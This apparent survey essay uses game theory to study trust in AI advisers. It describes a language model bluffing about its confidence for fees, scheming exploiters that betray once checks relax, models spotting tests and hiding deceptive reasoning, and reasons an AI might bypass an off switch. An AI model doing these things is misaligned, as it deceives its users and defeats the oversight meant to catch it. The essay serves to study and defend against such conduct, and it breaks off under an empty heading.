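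In equilibrium, a patient adviser with a fragile reputation bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the agent undecided about trusting it again. If it bluffed every time, a low report would be worth more than a bluff, but the agent would blame every failure on bad luck if the adviser never bluffed, so bluffing would carry no risk. When the probability of honesty is 0.5, the adviser bluffs on 41 percent of hard tasks. With k at 0.35, the agent forgives a failure half the time, which makes bluffing worth 0.35 + 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1, the same as a low report.

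Making this adviser still more patient by lowering k to 0.175 leads the agent to forgive three failures out of four, but the adviser bluffs as often as before. More trust raises the bluffing rate, from 21 percent when the probability of honesty is 0.4 to 70 percent when it is 0.6, because a more trusting agent blames more failures on bad luck.

### Evidence that appears only when the agent says yes

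In the fragile range, a strategic adviser has a reason to admit that a task is hard. A low report gives up the fee, but it also keeps the adviser from doing the task and failing. Wanting to avoid being tested therefore makes the adviser more honest in this range.

Concern for reputation can distort advice even without the fee. Arghal and colleagues describe an earlier model, *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2015), in which an expert cares only about its reputation. The expert tends to advise against action because doing so reduces what the audience learns. A higher initial reputation can even make the expert less credible. A company may therefore get too many warnings if it pays its adviser a fixed salary and judges it by the orders it recommends, or overconfident advice if it pays for each accepted task.

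Once the agent stops trusting the adviser, it stops seeing the adviser's results, so an able and honest adviser that loses trust through one unlucky failure can't win it back by doing good work. In the model, the agent considers only the current round, so it never accepts a doubtful task just to learn from it. Arghal and colleagues say that an agent that looked ahead would experiment, which would give the adviser less control over the evidence.

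### When it pays to hide confidence

A strategic adviser might also report low confidence about an easy task. This benefits the adviser only if the agent treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one.

Suppose only 20 percent of advisers were honest, and the strategic ones gave easy tasks low reports and hard tasks high reports. Out of 100 tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard, the agent would receive 56 low reports, 48 of them about easy tasks, and 44 high reports, only 12 of them about easy tasks. The agent would do better to accept the low reports. If 60 percent of advisers were honest, half of the low reports and 69 percent of the high ones would be about easy tasks. Honest advisers always give easy tasks high reports, so strategic advisers can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones.

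Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only when the probability of honesty is below 1/2, whatever the fee, the reward or the agent's effort. Under-reporting is also always accompanied by some bluffing. In one of their examples, the probability of honesty is 0.15 and the adviser finds 86 percent of tasks easy on average. A strategic adviser reports low confidence about every easy task and high confidence about 30 percent of the hard ones. The agent refuses every high report and accepts five out of six low ones. With the abilities in the table above, no equilibrium with under-reporting exists at any probability of honesty.

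### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (released in 2025), as the adviser. They told it its exact chance of success on each task, either 0.85 or 0.15, so that any false report would come from its incentives and not from a mistaken view of its abilities. The agent needed a success chance of at least 0.6.

They combined 25 pairs of beliefs about honesty and ability with four weights on the current fee, which gave 100 states. In each state, they showed the model an easy task 20 times and a hard task 20 times. The model first stated the payoff it expected from each report, in this round and the next, and then chose which report to give.

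The model reported high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, despite having information that it would probably fail them, and on 98 percent of the easy ones. In 75 of the 100 states, it bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks. The table compares the model's behavior with the equilibrium prediction in the 64 states that have one.

| Reputation | Patient adviser: model | Patient adviser: equilibrium | Impatient adviser: model | Impatient adviser: equilibrium |
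|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Fragile | 56% | 57% | 69% | 100% |

For a patient adviser with a fragile reputation, the model's rate closely matched the equilibrium rate only on average. The equilibrium rate varied from 14 to 93 percent depending on the agent's beliefs, while the model's rate hardly changed.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts mainly because it misjudged how the agent would behave. In states where the agent was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 0.68 on average. Where its reputation was robust, it expected less than half of the guaranteed next fee. When its estimates gave the two reports different expected payoffs, it picked the better one 95 percent of the time, so a model with more accurate estimates might bluff more.

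The researchers told the model that it was strategic, that its reports need not be true and that it should maximise its fees. These figures therefore measure how the model pursues a goal that rewards bluffing, not whether it would adopt such a goal unprompted. Arghal and colleagues point out that an adviser could acquire a similar goal without anyone intending it, since earlier research found that training on human feedback can make models manipulative or sycophantic.

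The bluffing rate also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 56 to 86 percent across the five versions with a reported rate. The headline figure of 56 percent comes from the version in which the model had to write out its expected payoffs first. When the prompt asked only for the report, the rate was 83 percent. The exact percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often another adviser would bluff, but the model bluffed often under every version.

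### Real mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked each one twice, once plainly and once as the first round of the game. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
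| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The gap doubled, but bluffing explains only part of the increase. Confidence rose by 0.035, while accuracy fell by 0.061, so nearly two-thirds of the change came from the model getting more questions wrong. Accuracy still fell when the researchers shortened the prompt, allowed longer answers or dropped the instruction to reason, and they couldn't identify the cause.

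The last row of the table matters more to an agent deciding which answers to rely on. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only half as well in the game as when the researchers asked plainly. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more were correct 87 percent of the time when asked plainly and 74 percent in the game. The model also stopped using most of the scale in the game and gave a confidence of exactly 1 in 56 percent of its reports.

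An agent could try to infer an adviser's confidence from its actions instead of asking for it. In the Delegate Game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. This works as a test because the model and its teammate share a goal. An adviser paid for each task would have a reason to keep the hard questions too.

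### What the agent loses

Arghal and colleagues estimate how much an agent would lose because of the model's bluffing. They define the gains from delegation as how much more the agent earns with a perfectly honest adviser than by doing everything itself. On average over the 100 states, an agent that believed every report would lose 68 percent of those gains.

An agent that knew how often the adviser bluffs and what share of advisers is honest and able would recover only 29 percent of the loss. It could not recover the other 71 percent, about 48 percent of the original gains, because the reports no longer contain the information it needs.

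The supplier search shows why scepticism helps so little. With an honest adviser, the agent earns 8 on easy tasks and 6 on hard ones, an average of 7.2, which is 1.2 more than it earns alone. Suppose half of all advisers are strategic and always report high confidence. Out of a hundred tasks, the agent then hands over 20 hard ones because of a bluff and earns 2 on each instead of 6. This lowers its average by 0.8 per task, two-thirds of the gain. Knowing about the bluffs doesn't help, because the agent should still hand over tasks with high reports when 75 percent of them would succeed.

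If only 10 percent of advisers are honest, an agent that believes every report earns 5.76 on average. A sceptical agent refuses the adviser's help and earns 6 by working alone. This recovers 0.24 of the 1.44 it would otherwise have lost, but it still can't tell which tasks are easy. Scepticism also helps most in Arghal and colleagues' results when the adviser is probably dishonest. There, the share of the loss that a sceptical agent can't recover rises from 59 percent when the probability of honesty is 0.1 to 95 percent when it is 0.9.

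Scepticism can do harm if the agent underestimates the advisers' ability. Arghal and colleagues consider a population in which every adviser is strategic. Able advisers find 80 percent of tasks easy, and the rest find 20 percent easy. An agent that believes every report does better than it would alone only if more than 64 percent of the advisers are able. Above 73 percent, the trusting agent also does better than a sceptical agent that knows about the bluffing but underestimates the advisers' ability, because the sceptical agent turns away advisers worth hiring.

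These estimates rest on some assumptions that the experiment didn't test. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round and assumed that strategic advisers always bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that low-ability advisers report the way the model did when it played a high-ability one. When they told the model that it had low ability, using a different prompt and 20 of the states, it bluffed 11 percentage points less, so the loss is probably somewhat overstated. But the loss could also be understated, because 68 percent is the lowest figure from any of their prompts, and the highest is 85 percent.

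### Limits of the model

Arghal and colleagues prove their theorems for two rounds. They argue that the second round can represent the rest of a longer relationship, since the adviser faces the same choice between a fee now and its reputation later. But a single later round can't show how trust might recover after several good results, or how an adviser would time its bluffs over many tasks of different sizes.

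The experiments had no human participants. A formula that applies Bayes' rule exactly took the agent's place, and in the mathematics experiment nobody acted on the reports. The loss estimates therefore don't show how much real users would lose, because people may be slower to notice bluffing or quicker to give up on an adviser after one failure. The paper is a preprint and covers one language model. Generative AI helped write the proofs, and the paper states that its authors reviewed all of that work.

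The flat fee is perhaps the easiest assumption to change in practice. Paying only for successful searches wouldn't be enough, because a bluff about a hard task would still earn the adviser 0.3 on average. If the adviser also had to pay the company for each failure, any penalty between about 0.43 and 9 would make hard tasks unprofitable and leave easy ones worth taking, even for an adviser with no reputation to protect. But the company could enforce these terms only if it could tell a failed search from a successful one.

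## Checking the adviser's work and testing it beforehand

Telling whether a search succeeded takes work. To check a recommended supplier, the company may have to order samples and pay an engineer to examine them. If each check costs more than the advice saves, the company can't check every recommendation and still benefit from the adviser. It has to decide how often to check, and whether it can learn something by testing the adviser before relying on it.

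### Checking less after a run of good work

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) treats trust as a way to check less. In its model, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of many rounds. An adviser cooperates by recommending what suits the user, and the user cooperates by continuing to use the adviser. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, both get 0. A player who checks what the other did loses 0.25.

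The players can use five strategies. Two of them, always cooperating and always defecting, never check the other player's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it has to check every round. The trusting strategy plays tit-for-tat until the other player's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. It then keeps cooperating and checks each round with a probability of 25 percent. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. The exploiting strategy cooperates until it has earned this trust and then always defects.

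Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players spend 12.5 each on checks and earn 37.5 each. Two trusting players spend about 3.7 each and earn 46.3 each. An exploiter paired with a trusting player defects about four times, on average, before a check exposes it. The exploiter earns about 10 in total, far less than it would have earned by cooperating. The trusting player loses about 12.5, mostly because it keeps checking after it has stopped cooperating. A company could avoid the loss from those later checks by ending the contract.

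With these payoffs, an exploiter earns more than a cooperator would if the trusting player checks less often than about once every 29 rounds.

To see which strategies spread, Han and colleagues let a population of 100 players imitate one another. Players are more likely to copy someone who earns more, and they occasionally try a new strategy. The researchers then calculate the fraction of time the population spends using each strategy.

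When checks are free, tit-for-tat and the trusting strategy do about equally well. As the cost of a check rises, tit-for-tat quickly disappears, and the trusting strategy is the most common until the cost reaches about 0.3. Above that, the population mostly defects.

The success of trust also depends on the stakes and the length of the relationship. In games of about 20 rounds, trust is most successful at medium stakes. If the payoffs shrink to a tenth while the cost of checking stays the same, checks aren't worthwhile and most players defect. If the payoffs are a thousand times larger, exploiters take over, because a few successful defections earn more than cooperating in the remaining rounds would. In longer games, trust remains viable at much higher stakes. A company should therefore be slowest to relax its checks when it expects only a few large orders.

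A moderate rate of checking is best, because frequent checks waste money and rare ones benefit exploiters. When checks are cheap and trusting players are careless, the population cooperates less than it would if nobody could use the trusting or exploiting strategies.

The model puts trusting players at a disadvantage by assuming that exploiters know exactly when the other player will start checking less often. Han and colleagues call this the worst case and advise users not to reveal their threshold. But the model also favors trusting players by assuming that a check always uncovers a defection.

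### Matching the checks to the order

The stake limit of δv/(1 − δ), the largest gain from betrayal that an adviser will pass up to keep its future business, assumes that the company always discovers a betrayal at once. If the agent checks each order with probability p, the adviser risks its future business only with probability p, and the limit becomes

p × δv/(1 − δ).

With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and earnings v of 1 per round, as before, checking only a quarter of the orders lowers the limit from 9 to 2.25. If the adviser could gain 4.5 by betraying the agent on an order, the agent needs to check that order with a probability of at least one half.

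This suggests a small change to the trusting strategy. After a good run, the agent can check small orders rarely but should keep checking large ones often. It should also randomly choose which orders to check, since an adviser that could predict the checks would behave well only when it expected one.

### Other kinds of relationship, and honest mistakes

Han and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma, a game that gives both players a strong temptation to defect. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to games with less conflict. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating if the other does, but loses by cooperating alone. In a snowdrift game, each player would like to leave the work to the other but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it.

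The trusting strategy is common in all three games, but it doesn't always increase cooperation. It helps most where the temptation to defect is high. In the stag hunt, it barely increases cooperation as long as nobody makes mistakes. Players who check help start cooperation there, but once it is established, players who always cooperate do just as well and lose no payoff to checking.

This result changes when players make mistakes, which Perret and colleagues model by giving each player a small probability of doing the opposite of what it intended. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. A trusting player misses any mistake in a round it doesn't check, so it doesn't retaliate. With mistakes, the trusting strategy increases cooperation in the stag hunt too, and in the prisoner's dilemma it helps most when players err in 2 to 3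 percent of rounds. For a company whose adviser is loyal but sometimes wrong, checking less can therefore preserve a good relationship as well as save money. But cutting the rate of checks from 25 to 4 percent reduces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though it increases cooperation in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game.

Perret and colleagues define trust as the decision to check less, which makes it an action rather than a belief. Researchers can therefore measure trust separately from cooperation by letting people pay for information about their partner and recording how often they do. Perret and colleagues cite an investment-game experiment in which participants checked less when checking cost money and less often in later rounds, much as the trusting strategy would.

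Perret and colleagues also compare their exploiter to a scheming AI system, one that appears aligned with its developers' aims until oversight relaxes. In the model, however, all players choose from the same strategies and a check reduces each player's payoff by the same amount, whereas an AI adviser may be able to monitor its user with far less effort than the user needs to monitor it. Lost trust also never returns in the model. The researchers expect that allowing it to return might help cooperation or give exploiters another chance.

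### Running a copy of the adviser first

Random checks expose an exploiter only after it has had a chance to do some harm. Because the adviser is software, the company may also be able to run a copy of it beforehand and see what it would do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to predict the other in this way.

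In the paper's main example, a saver can entrust $100,000 to an AI system run by a firm. If the system serves her faithfully, she and the firm each gain $25,000. If the firm has instructed it to steal, the firm gains $150,000 and she loses $100,000. She expects theft, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither gains anything. The firm then shares the system's code, so she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn exactly what it will do.

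This does not fully solve the problem. If the system were certain to be honest, the saver would have no reason to pay for the simulation, but if she never paid, the firm would gain by stealing. In the equilibrium where they do business, both therefore have to be unpredictable.

If the firm chooses theft with probability q, trusting blindly saves the saver the 7 that a simulation costs but exposes her to an expected loss of 100q. She is indifferent between trusting blindly and simulating when q is 0.07. If she trusts blindly with probability t, the firm gets 25 by being honest and an average of 150t by stealing, because a simulation would reveal the theft and she would refuse to invest. The firm is indifferent when t is 1/6. In equilibrium, the saver simulates five times out of six and the firm chooses theft 7 percent of the time. On average, she gains 16.25 and the firm gains 25.

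The result is partial trust. The saver checks often enough to make theft unattractive but not often enough to rule it out.

A cheaper simulation makes the firm more honest without making the saver check more often. If the cost falls from 7 to 1, the firm's rate of theft falls from 7 percent to 1 percent, but she still simulates five times out of six because her rate of checking depends only on what the firm stands to gain. If the simulation costs more than 20, she can't profit from the arrangement and won't use it. At any positive cost, there is also an equilibrium in which she expects theft and keeps her money, so offering a simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

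Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can do harm. In one of their examples, two partners could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect the proceeds with a password. If the other could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She foresees this, so she doesn't go into business with him.

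A prediction can even hurt the player who makes it. In another example, the simulated player has one option that is better for her whatever the simulator does, and when she takes it, he gets 2 and she gets 1. Once she knows that he will predict her choice and adapt to it, she can commit to her other option in advance, and his best reply then gives him 1 and her 2.

### When the adviser can act at random

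These results assume that the simulation reveals the adviser's exact action. If the adviser has a source of randomness that the company can't predict, the simulation may reveal only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can destroy the benefit of simulation.

Suppose honest advice now earns both sides 20, while a betrayal costs the company 100 and gains the adviser's owner 100. A simulation costs 2. An adviser that is honest 99 percent of the time is still worth using, so its owner can safely programme it to betray the company 1 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, the owner can keep reducing the adviser's honesty until it reaches 100/120, or about 83 percent, where the company expects to gain nothing from relying on it.

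The company has already paid for the simulation when it sees this figure, so the cost no longer affects its choice and it will still follow the advice. But before paying, it can foresee that it will never recover the 2, so it doesn't run the simulation. The owner then has no reason to keep the adviser honest, and the company is in its original position again.

The option of partial trust can make the arrangement worthwhile for the company. Suppose the company can also use the adviser in a safer way, which reduces each side's gain from honest advice to 10 and reduces both the company's loss and the owner's gain from a betrayal to 25. Full trust is then the company's better choice only if the adviser is honest at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 percent. An owner that wants full trust can't lower the adviser's honesty below that rate, at which the company's expected gain is about 5.9 before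 the cost of the simulation.

The payoffs imply an equilibrium in which the owner supplies the 88 percent adviser 92 percent of the time and otherwise supplies one that always betrays. The company simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise uses the adviser in the safer way without simulating. On average, the company gains about 3.4 and the owner about 17.

The safer option works here because the adviser can't tell which way the company is using it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting, and never picks a response when both players would prefer a different one, this kind of simulation never produces a new equilibrium that is better for both. If the company limits its exposure, it shouldn't let the adviser see the limit.

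One advantage of unpredictable randomness is that a partner who picks her password at random can let the other examine her strategy without revealing the password. The business in the earlier example can then go ahead.

### Tests that look like real work

A company usually tests an adviser by watching how it handles trial tasks, because it can seldom observe the adviser's strategy directly. A disloyal adviser that recognises a trial can behave well until the real work begins.

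Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what the company gains if the adviser can't tell a test from a real task. The company runs several tests, then decides whether to use the adviser for one real task. The adviser doesn't remember earlier tasks, which game theorists call imperfect recall, so it has to act the same way, or with the same probabilities, in every test and in the real task. A company that runs the software itself can create this condition by restarting it from the same state or running several copies, though it would be strange to assume the same of a person. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives another example, an AI system designed to delete what it knows about patients judged unsuitable.

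A disloyal adviser that can't tell whether a task is a test or real sometimes betrays the company during a test, which lets the company identify it and turn it away. Chen and colleagues call this screening. The same uncertainty sometimes leads the adviser to behave well on the real task, which they call disciplining.

The effect the company should aim for depends on how much the adviser wants the job. Suppose the company gains 2 from good work and loses 1 from a betrayal. A disloyal adviser gains R from a betrayal and loses 1 by doing good work. If the company doesn't use the adviser, both get 0.

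If R is 4, a disloyal adviser would accept the job even if it had to behave well 80 percent of the time. The company would then earn 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1, or 1.4, from an adviser it knew to be disloyal. If 30 percent of advisers are disloyal, the company can earn up to 1.82 on average by disciplining them, compared with 1.4 by screening them all out. If R is only 0.25, a disloyal adviser would agree to behave well at most 20 percent of the time. The company would lose money by using it, so screening is the best option. In general, screening is best when R is no greater than 1/G, where G is the company's gain from good work divided by its loss from a betrayal.

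A company that can commit in advance to a rule for using the adviser can get as close as it likes to these maximum payoffs by running enough tests. Without a commitment, it can still screen the adviser but can't fully discipline it. If the company can commit, screening still works when the adviser receives noisy clues about whether a task is real.

An outside firm's adviser will probably remember its earlier tasks. The company could then keep it unsure of when testing ends by choosing the number of tests at random. This works only if the company sometimes uses the adviser without having tested it properly, which it won't want to do when the time comes. Chen and colleagues show that random testing of an adviser with a memory is useless unless the company can commit to the plan.

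### How many tests honesty requires

The number of tests needed for discipline depends on what the adviser can gain and lose. Suppose a betrayal on a real task gains it 50, while a betrayal in a test, which the company always detects, costs it 10. The company mixes N tests with every real task, and the adviser can't tell them apart. An adviser that betrays the company every time gains 50 once and loses 10 on each of the N tests, for a total of

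50 − 10N.

It has no reason to betray the company if N is at least 5.

Now suppose the adviser can guess the setting correctly 80 percent of the time. It does best to betray the company only on tasks that look real. This includes 80 percent of the real tasks and 20 percent of the tests, so for every real task it expects to gain

0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 10N = 40 − 2N.

The company now needs at least 20 tests for every real task. More generally, if a betrayal gains g, detection costs c and the adviser guesses correctly with probability a, the requirement is

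N ≥ (g/c) × a/(1 − a).

The second factor is 1 for an adviser that can only guess at random, 4 at 80 percent accuracy, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. In this example, an adviser with 95 percent accuracy would need 95 tests for every real task and one with 99 percent accuracy would need 495, which would be impractical for a company's purchasing department.

The company can also change g and c. A spending cap that halves the gain from a betrayal also halves the number of tests needed. If the adviser spots tests with 80 percent accuracy, raising the penalty from 10 to 50 reduces the number needed from twenty to four. Making tests more realistic helps most when the adviser is good at spotting them. For example, reducing its accuracy from 99 to 95 percent cuts the number needed by about four-fifths.

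### Do language models recognise tests?

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier cases of systems behaving differently when tested. In one, people deliberately wrote software for Volkswagen cars that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. In another case, researchers tried to limit how fast digital organisms reproduced in an evolution experiment by checking them during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during those episodes and quickly the rest of the time, although nobody had planned this and the organisms couldn't reason about it.

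Language models have also identified tests from their content. Kovařík and colleagues cite developers' reports of models correctly recognising that they were being evaluated. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 worked out in its written reasoning what a test was probably for. These individual cases don't give a rate, so they can't be used to estimate the accuracy a in the formula above. Kovařík and colleagues wrote most of the paper in the first half of 2025. At that time, they judged models' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness, meaning a system's understanding of its own circumstances, to be "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive". They expected the scores to improve.

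Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Kovařík and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that developers penalised for showing deceptive reasoning. The model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues think methods that examine a model's internal workings may be more resistant to deception, but they don't assume these methods are immune.

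It's also unclear whether tests will become easier or harder for AI systems to recognize. More capable systems will help companies build realistic tests, but will also be better at spotting unrealistic ones. Some critics conclude that testing will fail against very advanced systems and that relying on it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that far from conclusive. I would give the critics' worry more weight when an adviser's owner sees thousands of genuine orders a day, because the adviser can compare a test with so many of them.

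### What a pass shows

Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times and will then use it 10,000 times, but only if every test is clean. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is disloyal and wants to write insecure code.

If a disloyal assistant wrote insecure code 1 percent of the time, whatever the circumstances, it would almost never pass the test. The odds that an assistant with a clean record was disloyal would be less than 1 in 20,000.

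A strategic assistant that can't recognise tests chooses how often to write insecure code. Suppose it values doing honest work no more than not being used. If it writes insecure code with probability x on every task, it passes a test of 1,000 tasks with probability (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰, and its payoff is proportional to x(1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰. That payoff is highest when x = 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37 percent chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes insecure code on about 10 in every 10,000 tasks.

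The clean record lowers the company's estimate of the chance that the assistant is disloyal from 50 to about 27 percent. Running more tests would barely change that figure, because a disloyal assistant would misbehave less often and still pass them all 37 percent of the time. But more tests would reduce the harm. With 10,000 tests, a disloyal assistant would write insecure code about once in 10,000 uses.

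The table extends the example to other disloyal assistants. Its figures for recognition and for a small profit from honest work follow from Kovařík and colleagues' formulas.

| Disloyal assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability of disloyalty after a pass | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1 percent of the time, with no strategy | 0.004% | Below 0.01% | 100 |
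| Strategic, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| The same, but profits slightly from honest work | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Recognises 1 percent of real tasks with certainty | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Always knows whether a task is a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The assistant that profits from honest work never misbehaves, provided each honest task is worth at least about a thousandth as much to it as a betrayal, because it would rather stay in use than risk failing a test. Its perfect record doesn't show whether it is loyal, but the company gets good work from it as long as any task might be a test. The purchasing adviser could be this kind of assistant, because it also earns a fee for honest work.

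The assistant that recognises 1 percent of real tasks is more worrying than that figure suggests. It behaves well whenever it is in doubt and misbehaves only when it is certain that a task is real, so no number of tests will expose it. More tests only make waiting more attractive. An adviser that guesses correctly 80 percent of the time, by contrast, still risks detection whenever it misbehaves. A company that cannot make its tests more realistic could instead restrict the real tasks to kinds that it can also simulate.

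Passing a test is even weaker evidence of loyalty if the company can't recognise bad work. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand that learned to look as though it was grasping an object, because that satisfied the people judging it. A disloyal adviser could similarly choose harm that resembles an honest mistake or that no test measures. The company could then conclude from a clean record only that the adviser avoids harm the company can detect.

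The pass also applies only to the version the company tested. Some HP printers accepted other manufacturers' ink cartridges during testing, then began rejecting them after a firmware update that HP's programmers had set to take effect several months later. The firm that runs the purchasing adviser can replace it overnight, and the company may not notice that its advice now comes from a system it has never tested.

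## An adviser that can be switched off: the off-switch game

However many tests an adviser has passed, the company will want to be able to stop it. But an adviser that can place orders itself may place one before anybody can object, which has much the same effect as disabling the switch. A system with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable or bypass the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask what would give an AI system a reason to leave the switch alone. They conclude that the system should want what the human wants, be unsure what that is, and treat the human's decision as information about what they want.

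### Act, wait or switch off

Suppose the adviser has found an order that it could place for the company. It has three options:

- It can place the order at once, without giving the company a chance to object.
- It can propose the order and wait. The company then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off.

The order is worth U to the company, and switching off is worth 0. The company knows U, while the adviser knows only how probable each possible value is. The adviser tries to maximize the company's payoff.

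Let U be 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Placing the order at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the adviser waits, the company approves the order when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is never worse when the company decides correctly. It then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and the average of the larger number can't be below the average of U or below 0. If the adviser thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. Its advantage over the adviser's next best option is the smaller of

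P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0],

which are 6 and 4 in the example, so the adviser gains 4 by waiting.

This works only because the company's decision depends on U. If the adviser were switched off at random, for example by a power cut, waiting would be worth some fraction of the order's average value, and the adviser would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

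### When the company makes mistakes

Now suppose the company decides wrongly with probability e, whether the order is good or bad. Waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the adviser thinks the order is probably good, it should wait only if the company is less likely to be wrong than the adviser is.

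| Adviser's probability that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the company never errs | Error rate above which the adviser acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

An adviser that learns more about the company therefore has less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the adviser can learn about U only from the company's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

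A larger possible loss gives the adviser more reason to wait for the company's decision. If a bad order lost 500 instead of 10, an adviser that was 99 percent sure would still wait for a company that erred up to about a third of the time. People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error. But the researchers don't think an AI system should always defer. They say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

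When the adviser is confident, a small obstacle is enough to stop it from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking becomes the worse option if the assistant mishears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes" more than about 1.2 percent of the time. It is also worse if the interruption reduces the value to the user by more than 0.5.

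Neth also questions whether the assistant would value learning at all. The argument for waiting resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never makes a decision maker expect to do worse. The theorem assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An AI system that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic system has reason to doubt that it will always update correctly.

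Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that if a designer tries to solve these problems by making the adviser more uncertain than its evidence justifies, the adviser becomes worse at picking which order to propose. The loss grows with the number of orders available.

Later work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the AI system has and any pattern of human error, and shows that the system's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the system learn a person's preferences from her choices, some of which are random because the options are too similar. They also find that the system leaves the switch alone only if it remains uncertain about her preferences.

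### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the company knows everything relevant that the adviser knows, which is rarely true when a company hires an adviser for its knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that even an AI system with the same aims as a perfectly rational human may do best by not asking the human.

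In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the two versions. Legacy code works on 1.0 and modern code works on 2.0. Both kinds are equally likely, and only the assistant knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

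| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, the expected payoff from running the code is (3 − 5)/2, or −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5)/2, or 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well. Running legacy code on version 2.0 loses 1, which she could prevent if the assistant asked. But asking would also lead her to refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it gains 3.

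If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, so the average would rise to 2 and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI system can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the system knows, or if the system can tell her all of it. If the AI system knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

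### Why more information may not help

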